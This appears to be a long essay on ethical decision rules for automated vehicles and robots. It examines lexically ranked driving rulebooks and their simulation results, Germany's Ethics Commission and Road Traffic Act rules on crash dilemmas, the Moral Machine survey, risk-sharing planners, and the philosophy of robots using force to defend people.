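A ranking identifies the better of two trajectories, but a car also has to find a trajectory it can drive. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding one. Every rule belongs to a class of equally important rules, and the classes have a strict order, so any two rules can be compared.

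The software first looks for controls that satisfy every rule. If none exist, it lets the car break rules in the lowest class only, then in the second-lowest only, then in both, before moving up to the third class. It stops at the first combination that works. It penalises each violation it allows according to its size, with larger penalties for higher classes. It never relaxes the limits of the car's brakes and steering. The software enforces rules with control barrier functions, which are conditions on steering and acceleration that stop the car from crossing a boundary, such as the minimum distance from a pedestrian.

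Xiao and colleagues tested a ranking of eight driving rules in simulation, scoring violations from 0 to 1. In one scenario, the car met a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, and the gaps it had to leave grew with its speed. No trajectory satisfied all eight rules. The software relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, the minimum speed limit, and found a slow trajectory that had a violation score of 0.539 on that rule and obeyed the rest. They also used the method to judge hand-drawn trajectories. One scored 0.682 on the same rule and failed because the software had found a better trajectory.

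Another scenario exposed a weakness in the ranking. A parked car, which a pedestrian had just got out of, blocked an automated car's way. The software stopped the automated car, breaking only the minimum speed rule. This was correct under the ranking, which put staying in lane above keeping up speed. Xiao and colleagues thought stopping might not be desirable, so they relaxed the lane rule as well and the car drove round, as most drivers would. To do this, they had to overrule their own priorities. A rule against getting stuck, ranked above lane-keeping, would have produced the same result within the ranking. One of Censi and colleagues' examples has such a rule.

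### When a tiny gain outranks everything below it

The same scenario illustrates the main objection to lexical orders, which is that a tiny violation of a higher-ranked rule outweighs even a large violation of a lower-ranked one. A hand-drawn trajectory scored 0.01 for passing too close to a moving vehicle and 0.025 for leaving its lane. The software's alternative kept the full distance, but scored 0.028 for leaving its lane and 0.742 for driving too slowly. The hand-drawn trajectory failed because of its 0.01 for passing too close. Xiao and colleagues accepted that failing every trajectory that has a slightly better alternative could reject too many, and suggested a "Provisional Pass" that would prompt a closer look.

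*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough solution, sorting violations into bands. Driving 0.5 km/h over the limit and driving 1 km/h over might fall into the same band, with 10 km/h over in a higher one. The software compares trajectories by band and ignores differences within a band. The car that swerved into parked cars for a slightly lower risk to a pedestrian would brake instead if the risks to the pedestrian from braking and swerving fell into the same band.

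Bands also let weights reproduce a lexical order. In Halder and colleagues' example, a car approaching a broken-down vehicle must avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order. The collision score is 0 or 1, the progress score 0 to 6 and the lane score 0 to 3, and the software multiplies them by 32, 4 and 1. The worst progress and lane scores add up to only 27 (6 × 4 + 3), so they can never outweigh a collision. Pulling out and returning to the lane scores 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. Staying in lane but making little progress scores 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 20. A trajectory with a collision that scores 1, 4 and 0 totals 48. The software then only has to find the trajectory with the lowest total.

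Someone still has to choose the bands. Two trajectories with almost the same violation can fall on either side of an edge, and banding can reverse the order of two trajectories when it hides a real difference on a high-ranked rule. Halder and colleagues tested the effect of banding on 10,000 random problems, each with eight rules and a point moving along a line. The more bands they used, the closer the results came to those of the unbanded lexical order. This is useful to a designer who wants a faster way to compute the original order, but less reassuring to someone who objects to that order, because very narrow bands let tiny differences decide the outcome again.

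Their bands would not change the illustration's result either, because perfect compliance has a band of its own and an at-fault score of 0 still beats 0.1. To ignore the 0.1, a designer would have to build a tolerance into the rule and decide how much at-fault harm is small enough to disregard, which is similar to choosing a weight.

### Rules that nobody has ranked

Another objection is that some rules may be incomparable, but a car still has to choose what to do. Censi and colleagues describe a car passing an obstacle, with one rule for staying in lane and another for keeping a safe distance. If neither rule outranks the other, a tight pass inside the lane is neither better nor worse than a wide pass across the line. In tests with a stationary vehicle, the planner crossed the line when the distance rule ranked higher and stayed in lane when the lane rule ranked higher.

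Censi and colleagues regard the gaps in the ranking as an advantage. A regulator could set the most important priorities and let manufacturers choose the others, as long as each manufacturer completes the ranking before its cars drive. Leaving the choice to manufacturers seems reasonable when a car passes a parked van, but it is more troubling when the car passes a cyclist, which is Lemley and Casey's example of a choice that moves risk between road users.

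A complete ranking may also suit some situations but not others. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, puts rules into groups that users can reorder for different contexts. An ambulance on duty, for example, may need progress ranked above the rules of the road so that it can drive against the traffic. The benchmark's software can also reorder the groups to match people's preferences between trajectories as closely as possible. This could help with comfort or local driving habits, but people may prefer a manoeuvre for how it looks without having considered who bears its risks. Censi and colleagues allowed rules learned from data near the bottom of the ranking but kept the safety rules at the top written by hand.

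### Uncertain outcomes

The discussion so far has assumed that each trajectory's score is known. A real car has to estimate where everyone is and what they will do next, and a pedestrian its sensors miss does not affect any trajectory's score. The Zoe in the crash test chose correctly under its ranking, but the vehicles it was avoiding were not there.

Probabilities also make the problem of tiny gains worse. Suppose B's at-fault score of 0.1 stands for a 2% chance of a crash with a severity of 5. Almost every manoeuvre in traffic carries some such risk, so two options will hardly ever tie exactly on the top rule, and under a strict ranking the rules below it would almost never matter. Asimov's First Law has the same problem with slight risks. A rulebook that uses probabilities therefore needs some form of tolerance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*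 (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* begin to adapt rulebooks to uncertainty, but better risk comparisons cannot make up for a sensor that fails to detect someone.

### A test on recorded traffic

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, tested a compromise between ranking driving rules and weighting them. They sorted the rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Their software squares each tier's violations and multiplies them by 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. A strict ranking would need a separate calculation for each tier, but the weighted version needs only one, which makes it practical to plan a new trajectory ten times a second.

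The weights favour the higher tiers but do not guarantee that they decide the outcome. Suppose at-fault collisions in the illustration belong to the top tier and collisions caused by others to the second. B's weighted total is then 1,000,000 (0.1² × 100 million) and A's is 900,000 (3² × 100,000), so the software picks A, which is slightly lower. If B's at-fault score were 0.09 instead of 0.1, its total would be 810,000 and the software would pick B. Squaring reduces the effect of small violations, so even a thousandfold difference between weights is less strict than it looks. This is useful when the gain in a higher tier is tiny, but it also lets a big enough benefit in a lower tier outweigh a small breach of safety.

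Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the software in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. It averaged 93.6% compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver's actions. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. The software's compliance was 2.9 percentage points lower than the human's on the rule against driving on unsuitable surfaces and 2.3 points lower on the speed limit. These lapses were concentrated in the hardest scenes.

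To test whether the ranking helped, the engineers gave all four tiers the same weight, and the shortfall against the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When they raised every weight to the safety tier's level, the shortfall was 1.03 points, so heavy penalties without a ranking did not help. These comparisons are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ranked version runs from a shortfall of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52. In a further test on 40 scenes, the shortfall fell steadily from 1.08 to 0.68 points as the engineers widened the gaps between the weights, which supports the ranking.

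The lorry's software usually finished each calculation within the tenth of a second available. With a 90-millisecond limit, the median time was about 28 milliseconds and the longest was 104. Without the limit, the longest was 5.74 seconds. The simulator also gave the software perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including those on stop signs and giving way at crossings, had no term of their own in its calculations. Hajieghrary and colleagues present the software as a research prototype, and it has not been shown to be safe on a road.

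In every planning cycle, the software records how far the car departed from each rule it includes. After an accident, this record could help investigators distinguish a bad ranking of the rules, which the manufacturer could change, from a situation in which every option was bad. But the record contains only what the software took to be true. If the sensors missed a pedestrian, the record could show full compliance up to the moment of impact.

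## Germany's rules on choosing whom a car endangers

In Germany, the transport minister asked a commission of 14 people which driving rules should rank highest. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, the president of the automobile club ADAC, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, which were advice to the government and had no legal force.

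Most of the rules cover matters such as licensing, data and the handover of control to a driver. The rules on crashes start from the idea that a car should drive defensively and anticipate danger, so that terrible choices rarely arise. The state should license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Rules 7 to 9 deal with the crashes that still happen.

### People, animals and property

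Rule 7 gives human life top priority. When a car cannot avoid all harm, its software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. According to the commentary, if no person will be hurt, protecting highly developed animals, such as dogs and horses, should come before avoiding simple property damage. The result is a lexical order of people, then these animals, then property.

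The Commission knew that this ranking could backfire. A car that hits a road tanker instead of a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and one that damages the wrong piece of equipment might cut off a city's electricity. Such damage can injure people later, so minimising injuries would require the car to predict the consequences of each collision. The Commission chose the simple ranking anyway because it judged that engineers could build it and that it would prevent the most harm in most cases. That seems reasonable for a car that can barely distinguish between types of lorry.

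A bigger gap is that Rule 7 doesn't specify how likely an injury must be before the car accepts the damage. Engineers have to add a tolerance for tiny differences in risk to any strict ranking, and the Commission did not provide one.

### Choosing between people

Goodall asked in 2014 whether it should matter how many passengers, if any, are on a bus veering towards an automated car, and whether they are adults or children. Under Rule 9, their age must not matter, because the rule strictly forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

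The rule is less clear about whether the number of victims matters. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, which means treating one person's death as justified because it saves others. But the next sentence reads, "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

The ban comes from German constitutional law. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people this way, because that treats them as mere instruments for rescuing others.

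The Commission defends the permission by comparing it to vaccination. A compulsory vaccine may harm a few people, but it lowers everyone's risk, and nobody knows in advance whom it will harm. Likewise, a program that minimises the number of victims could be acceptable if it reduces every road user's risk equally, because even the people it eventually harms would have had an interest in it beforehand.

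But the comparison also seems to justify offsetting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country of one million people has 100 emergencies a year in which a car will kill five people unless it swerves and kills one. If cars never swerve, they kill 500 people a year, and each resident's annual risk is 1 in 2,000. If they always swerve, they kill 100, and the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. Swerving therefore passes the vaccination test if everyone has the same chance of being in each position. But in each case the car kills one person to save five, which the ban forbids.

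The Ethics Commission refuses to draw that conclusion and holds that a person's life may not be offset against other lives, even in an emergency. It treats programming differently from the hijacked plane mainly because the programmer does not know who the victims will be. This distinction is weak, because Parliament did not know who would be on the plane when it passed the Aviation Security Act either, and by the time a car swerves, its sensors will have picked out a particular person.

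The requirement that everyone's risk fall equally is harder to meet, because people on real roads are not equally likely to be in the smaller or the larger group. Someone who always cycles alone will often be in the smaller group and hardly ever in the larger one, so a policy of swerving towards the smaller group could raise her risk while lowering that of bus passengers. If the Commission meant the condition strictly, it rules out most programs that use victim counts to choose whom to endanger. Slower driving and earlier braking would usually meet the condition, because they reduce injuries without choosing a victim.

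But the Commission gave minimizing the number of people injured or killed as an example of programming that could be justified. It also considered emergencies in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them a car can save. It thought saving as many as possible might be reasonable in these cases, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

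The best way to reconcile the two sentences is probably to build on that last case. A car with failed brakes, sliding towards six people, may steer to hit one of them instead of five, but it may not turn towards a bystander on the pavement. German law already accepts advance rules about who lives when donor organs are allocated. There, the patients are all in danger, and nobody takes an organ from a healthy person to save them. The distinction also fits the final sentence of Rule 9, under which people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

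This distinction is less clear in traffic, however, because a rule about sacrifice works best when outcomes are certain, and in traffic they mostly are not. A pedestrian near the kerb may have a 5% chance of being hit and one in the road a 60% chance, and it is not obvious whether the first is "already in danger".

### Passengers, bystanders and the cliff

In the Commission's own, harder example, a highly automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. It can drive over the cliff and kill its occupant, or continue and risk killing the children.

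The Commission holds that nobody may require a car's user to give up his life for others, which counts against driving off the cliff. It also holds that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved, which counts against continuing, at least if children playing in the road are uninvolved. The Commission does not define "uninvolved".

Under Rule 8, some dilemmas have no programmable answer that is beyond ethical question. The rule contrasts the programmer with a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several. The driver acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide that, in the circumstances, he was not culpable. A programmer writes a general instruction months earlier and under no such pressure, so the same leniency is harder to apply to the programmer. The Commission suggested that an independent public agency collect the lessons of real accidents.

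If its software has no instruction for the hillside case, the car will presumably brake in its lane, and the children will bear the remaining risk. Leaving a dilemma unprogrammed therefore amounts to choosing the default. Braking in lane is defensible because it is predictable, but somebody should justify that choice openly.

### What became law

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. Section 1e of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

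| Issue | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| People against property or animals | Accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury | Consider the importance of each interest; human life has highest priority |
| Age, gender and similar features | No distinctions | No weighting by personal features when lives are in danger |
| Offsetting victims | Forbidden | No express rule |
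| Fewer injuries overall | "May be justifiable" | General duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| People who did not create the risk | Others must not sacrifice them | No express rule |
| Occupants | No duty to sacrifice themselves | No express rule |

The statute thus contains the easier half of the Commission's ranking, but it has no rule on numbers, and this is the most important omission. The number of people in a car's path is not a personal feature, so a manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce harm allows or even requires its software to count them. But the constitution ranks above the Road Traffic Act, and a court could still use the reasoning in the hijacked-plane case to reject this argument. Manufacturers therefore don't know whether their software may count victims.

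The Act is more specific about everyday conflicts. If a driverless car can continue only by breaking traffic law, as when a broken-down lorry blocks its lane beside a solid line, it must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. It then suggests manoeuvres to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve one. If the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stay safe. This puts human safety above human orders, much as Asimov's laws do. A rulebook would have let the car decide by itself whether to cross the solid line. German law gives that decision to a person whenever there is time, which there isn't in a crash.

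Checking whether a car follows the statutory ranking may be difficult. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority must be satisfied that it does before approving it. The car's holder must store 13 kinds of data, including speed, acceleration and system-monitoring data, after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The list does not expressly include the software's estimates of whom each manoeuvre would endanger, which an investigator would most want to see.

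The three conditions have the same wording in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of November 2023 and in the version incorporating amendments up to 12 May 2026. The newer version also accepts cars with European type approval, but they must still meet the German technical requirements, including the ranking. Cars whose driver must take over on request fall under older sections of the Act, which don't contain the ranking.

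These rules have had little testing in practice. The German parliament's research service reports in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) that manufacturers had not introduced driverless cars in significant numbers by May 2026, although several cities were running trials and some companies planned to launch robotaxis that year. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop even their systems that require a driver ready to take over, citing high costs and low demand.

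### Forty million opinions

The German rules came from a committee. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put similar questions to the public through an online survey called the Moral Machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, having collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

Each question showed a car that could not stop. The participant decided who would die by choosing whether the car stayed on course or swerved. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Varying the combinations let the researchers estimate how much each factor changed people's choices.

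The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The first is consistent with Rule 7. The Commission could not agree on the second. The third directly conflicts with Rule 9 and section 1e.

Participants also tended to favour people of higher social status, and the preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues grouped countries into three broad clusters they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries, and stronger in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. Participants in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between rich and poor victims.

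It would be a mistake to turn these answers into law. The participants were volunteers who found the survey online, not a representative sample of any country. They chose between certain deaths, whereas a real car might be choosing between a 2% and a 3% chance of a broken leg. They were also shown each victim's status, which encouraged them to consider it. A car that followed local opinion would change whom it protects when it crossed a border. In some places it would protect the rich better than the poor, which equal rights are partly meant to prevent even when a majority wants it.

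People's answers about whom a car should endanger may not predict what they would accept for themselves. In experiments published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protected them.

The preference for saving more lives deserves more respect than the preference for saving people of high status. It is a serious moral position with many defenders, and if most people hold it, a government that forbids cars to choose by the number of victims should expect to explain why. The survey is poor evidence of what the law should be, though it is a good guide to where a law will need explaining.

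### Distributing risk instead of choosing victims

The Commission and the Moral Machine mostly deal with who should be hit. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich started from the smaller risks that every manoeuvre creates. In 2023 they published a planner designed to distribute those risks fairly. It follows recommendations that Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues made for the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020).

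The planner estimates each person's risk on each possible trajectory by multiplying the probability of a collision by the severity of the harm it would cause. Goodall's 2014 formula did the same but added the results into one total. A total doesn't show who bears the risk, so Geisslinger and colleagues combined it with a principle of equal treatment and a principle of priority for the worst-off. They also considered who was responsible for a danger and set a maximum acceptable risk.

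A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the first three can lead to different choices. An automated car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist or pull out wide. Severity runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm). A close pass has a 2% chance of hitting the cyclist with a severity of 0.5, so the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. The table gives risks in thousandths, so this one appears as 10.

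| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10 | 2 |
| Passenger in the automated car | 1 | 5 |
| Driver of the oncoming car | 0 | 5 |
| Total risk | 11 | 12 |
| Inequality (sum of the differences between each pair) | 20 | 6 |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 10 | 5 |
| Sum of the three measures | 41 | 23 |

A planner that minimised total risk would pass close, because 11 is less than 12. Adding the other measures with equal weight reverses the choice. The planner would then pass close only if total risk had more than 19 times the weight of each other measure. This weighted trade-off concerns how to share danger among people, not how to weigh injuries against damage to parked cars.

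A planner that minimised only inequality could choose a manoeuvre that gave all three people a risk of 10. Compared with the close pass, this would be no better for the cyclist and worse for the other two. Including total risk as well prevents this choice.

The planner complies with the German ban on using personal features as long as it ignores them when estimating the severity of harm. Ignoring age makes those estimates less accurate, because the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old. Software that took age into account would often give older people more room. Most Moral Machine participants wanted cars to favor younger people instead, but Rule 9 prohibits favoring either group.

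It is less clear whether the planner offsets victims. Its measure of total risk lets small benefits to many people outweigh a larger risk to one, and the priority for the worst-off limits this without forbidding it. But the risk is only a few in a thousand, and moving some of it from a cyclist to two people inside cars hardly amounts to sacrificing them. The Ethics Commission's language suits the rare case in which somebody is certain to die. Most of the time, it is better to follow the Commission's advice to drive defensively, and wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has passed, than to take either trajectory in the table.

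Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. A simulation can show how a choice of weights shifts risk between road users, but that choice depends on estimates of the probability and severity of harm, and an error in them could expose a cyclist to far more risk than the planner calculated.

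## Robots that use force to protect a victim

The German rules concern people who happen to be in a car's way, whereas a man stabbing someone has created the danger himself. A robot beside him might have to hurt him to save his victim. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* that this could one day be permissible. Police have used force through remotely controlled robots, but the proposal concerns ordinary machines that happen to be nearby, such as care robots, cleaning robots or automated cars. A robot might spend 99% of its time cleaning and defend someone once or twice in its working life.

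Cooney and colleagues use "robot self-defence" to mean a robot's use of force against an attacker who puts a person in the robot's care in immediate physical danger, when that person cannot safely retreat. They leave out robots that protect only themselves, because an owner can repair or replace a robot. Many of the ways a robot could help involve no force, such as sounding an alarm, calling the police, filming the attacker or standing in his way. The hard case is when attacker and victim are pressed together and the next blow could kill.

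Cooney and colleagues set three conditions for a robot to use force. An attack must be under way or about to start, and nothing short of force will stop it. Acting must be likely to cause less harm than not acting. And the robot must perceive and act well enough to justify confidence that it has understood the scene and can stop the attack. In their imagined example, set in 2044, a man with a knife comes up behind a woman who has just arrived home in an automated car. The car blocks his path, sounds an alarm and floods the area with red light, but it doesn't touch him, because her country does not let cars use force. When he catches her anyway, the building's humanoid caretaker pushes him back with the least force it calculates will work, and the police take over the humanoid by remote control. Cooney and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon.

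The condition about harm has a flaw. If two men are trying to kill one woman and a robot can save her only by killing both, more people die if it acts than if it stands by. Yet few people would conclude that the robot must let her die. Cooney and colleagues think that a larger gang makes it more desirable to help the victim, but a plain count of harms would make it less desirable.

### Why an attacker is different from a bystander

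Philosophers explain the difference by saying that the attackers are liable to defensive harm. A person is liable to a harm in this sense if he has no right against it in the circumstances, whether or not he owes damages. In the basic example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a man is trying to kill someone out of jealousy, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The victim does not wrong the attacker by throwing it, and the attacker has no claim to compensation and may not fight back.

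Harming a bystander requires a separate, lesser-evil justification. The bystander keeps her right not to be harmed, so a defender may override it only to prevent something much worse, and many people think that someone then owes her compensation. Suppose a robot can reach a knifeman only by knocking over a woman standing between them. It may perhaps break her wrist to save the victim's life, but it may not kill her to save one other person. It may break the attacker's wrist even if the good done doesn't greatly outweigh the harm.

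Proportionality therefore has to limit both harm to people who are liable (narrow proportionality) and harm to everyone else (wide proportionality). The narrow limit allows a defender to do a lot of harm, but not any amount. For example, if a woman is about to slap a guest for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, the guest may not stop her with a flamethrower, even if nothing else would work. When several people attack one victim, the usual approach is to compare the harm to each attacker separately with the harm the victim faces, which would let the robot kill both men. Many philosophers are uneasy that this sets no limit on the number of attackers a defender may kill, particularly if the attackers are not fully to blame.

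They also disagree about who is liable to defensive force, which matters for a machine. On the culpability account, only a blameworthy attacker is liable. On the responsibility account, he need only be of sound mind, in control of his actions and aware that they are dangerous. On the causal account, he is liable if he will violate the victim's rights unless someone stops him. A man swinging an axe during a psychotic episode is liable only on the causal account.

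A robot may be able to see who is swinging the axe but not whether he is to blame, so engineers will be tempted to adopt the causal account, which a robot can apply without judging blame. That account is a reasonable basis for blocking or shoving the man, which does little harm if he turns out to be ill, but a poor basis for killing him.

Even against a liable attacker, the necessity condition requires a defender to use the least harmful means that will work. When the defender compares the options, harm to a liable person counts for less. For example, if a victim can escape a killer either by pushing him off a ledge, which would break the killer's leg, or by jumping off, which would break the victim's own arm, the victim may push. The chance of success also matters. If killing the attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 10% chance, killing may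 be necessary. If breaking the arm has a 70% chance, killing may not be necessary.

### A defender with no life to lose

Some philosophers think that people may give their own lives extra weight in self-defence. This would explain why someone might be allowed to kill a person who has done nothing wrong. In an example from Robert Nozick, the wind blows a man down a well towards someone trapped at the bottom, who will be crushed unless she vaporises him with a ray gun. If she may fire, it could be because her own life is at stake, which is a reason that a stranger watching from the top doesn't have.

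A robot has no personal permission to use force unless its owner can transfer hers to it, and philosophers disagree about whether she can. If a robot guards strangers, its use of force has to be justified by the attacker's liability to be harmed or as the lesser evil.

The necessity requirement is also stricter for a robot. The victim on the ledge could push the killer because the alternative would have left him with a broken arm. If a robot could end the same attack by letting itself fall off the ledge, damaging only its casing, breaking the killer's leg would be hard to justify. A robot can also put its body between a knife and a victim, since the blows would then damage only property, which Germany's Ethics Commission ranked below injury to people. But the victim is still in danger, so a robot cannot try one gentle method after another while the attacker keeps stabbing.

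If a robot uses too much force, no one can use fear as an excuse. The engineer sets the robot's maximum force in advance, under no more pressure than the programmer in Germany's Rule 8.

The engineer also decides which gentler methods the robot will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who could stop a killer with a Taser, destroys the Taser, and then has only a gun. Shooting the killer then seems unlikely to count as necessary, and the same may be true if the victim left the Taser at home knowing that an attack was likely. Daniel Schwartz argues that the shooting could still be permissible as the lesser evil. Jonas Haeg thinks that a defender's earlier choices matter only when the attacker is not to blame, and that even then they make defence harder to justify but don't rule it out.

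A manufacturer makes this choice for every robot it sells. If it gives its robots arms strong enough to break bones but no siren, it is in effect like the person who left the Taser at home, except that its choice applies to thousands of robots. How much this counts against the manufacturer depends on the cost of the missing equipment. A siren is cheap, but the nets and sticky foam that Cooney and colleagues suggest for trapping attackers would cost more and create dangers of their own.

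A capable robot might also change what the victim may do. *Agent-centred* necessity considers only each defender's own options, so if one defender can stop an attack by causing five units of harm and another by causing three, each may use their own least harmful method. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues instead for *target-centred* necessity, which limits the harm to the attacker to the lowest amount any willing defender could cause, here three units. The paper reasons that defensive harm is meant to stop a threat, not to punish, so it shouldn't matter which defender can stop it with the least harm.

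On the target-centred view, a woman with a gun may not shoot her attacker if a robot is about to pin him to the ground. But she will seldom know what the robot is about to do. The paper accepts that someone who can't count on a rescuer may act on the evidence she has, even if greater force turns out to have been unnecessary. It would be unreasonable to ask her to risk her life on a guess about the robot's next action. Trusting a robot too much is also dangerous. Cooney and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed a robot they had already seen malfunction.

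Self-defence is normally optional, whereas defending others may be a duty if the burden on the rescuer is not excessive. A robot has no life to risk, so the usual reason for staying out of a fight does not apply. This puts some pressure on the people who decide what the robot can do, though it does not give the robot itself a duty. Cooney and colleagues ask whether a victim could sue the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner that kept cleaning during an attack and drowned out the calls for help.

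The victim may not want to be defended. Several philosophers think a valid refusal rules out defence on that person's behalf, unless other victims also need help. A victim of domestic violence may refuse because she fears what her partner will do once the robot has gone. Even a trained person who knows the couple would find it difficult to judge whether such a refusal is valid, and a robot that has just heard a scream has little information to judge by.

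### Double effect as a computer program

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle for judging actions with both good and bad results. It can permit someone to cause a harm as a side effect when it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to the good result. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) translates most of the doctrine into formal logic, so that a program can try to prove whether an action complies.

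| Condition | In ordinary words | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action is not forbidden | It cannot prove a duty to refrain |
| 2 | The good outweighs the bad by a set margin | Net utility exceeds a positive number, γ |
| 3 | The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones | At least one good effect is among its intentions, and no bad effect is |
| 4 | The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | No good effect depends on a bad one |
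| 5 | The agent would rather not have to act; the action is unavoidable | Left for future work |

For the second condition, a function μ gives each state of the world a value at each moment. For every moment from just after the action to a chosen horizon, H, the program adds the values of the states the action starts and subtracts the values of the states it ends. The total must be greater than γ. A later horizon makes the test stricter, because the total includes effects further in the future.

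Checking the third condition requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two automated cars, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car meets the condition, even though both behave identically. A program cannot check intentions in a sealed system, and asking the system to report them means trusting the report. This is a serious obstacle for robots controlled by neural networks, which are hard to inspect.

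To check the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement about the things involved in the bad effect from its knowledge base. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on two versions of the trolley problem, each with two people in danger. In one, a switch diverts the trolley into a third person. In the other, someone pushes the third person in front of it. Each death counted as −1 and γ was 0.5, so both actions passed on utility. When the program deleted the third person, the switch still saved the two, but the push no longer did because there was nobody to push. The program therefore approved the switch and rejected the push.

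Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, extended the idea to attackers. They want guns to contain software that locks them when firing would be wrong. In one simulation, the software proved that a would-be killer's gun must lock. In another, it took three seconds to prove that a gun must stay unlocked because double effect permitted its user to kill an attacker and save four police officers. But Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain why killing the attacker would not count as a means of saving the officers.

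On an ordinary understanding, the shot violates the fourth condition because the attacker's injury is what saves the officers. If the bullet had struck him and left him unhurt, he would have carried on. Breaking his arm violates the condition for the same reason. A shove is different because it helps the victim by moving the attacker two metres away. It would have worked just as well if he had landed on a mattress without a bruise.

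The program's test gives the opposite answer for the shot, but only because deleting every statement about the attacker also deletes the attack. The victims then survive, so the test classifies his death as a side effect rather than a means. Harm to any lone attacker would pass for the same reason, no matter how the harm helped the victims. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of means "far from perfect". They designed it for trolley problems, where the person who dies is not the source of the danger.

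The missing fifth condition makes this worse. It is the only one that requires the action to be unavoidable, which is close to requiring it to be necessary. The other four can be met without comparing the action with its alternatives. A program without the fifth condition could approve shooting an attacker whom a shove would have stopped, because saving the victim by killing the attacker may still meet the γ threshold.

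Properly applied, double effect would let robots block and shove an attacker but not shoot him. That is an attractive rule for a cleaning robot, but it depends on giving the attacker the same protection as the bystander next to the trolley. Some philosophers hold that an attacker may be liable to serious harm that stops him from posing a threat, such as being shot to end his own attack, but only to lesser harm if it makes use of him, as dragging him in front of someone else's bullet would. It would be better for a robot's rules to keep the ban on harmful means for people who are not liable, and to limit force against the attacker to what is necessary and proportionate. The program would then have to identify the attacker, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version has no way of handling uncertainty.

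### When most alarms are false

Suppose that one in every 10,000 encounters a robot observes is a real attack, and that its detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever attacks are rare enough. In 10,000 encounters, the robot will probably detect the one real attack, but it will also raise a false alarm in 1% of the 9,999 harmless encounters, or about 100 times. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real, so a robot that used force at every alarm would use it in about 100 harmless encounters for each attack it stopped.

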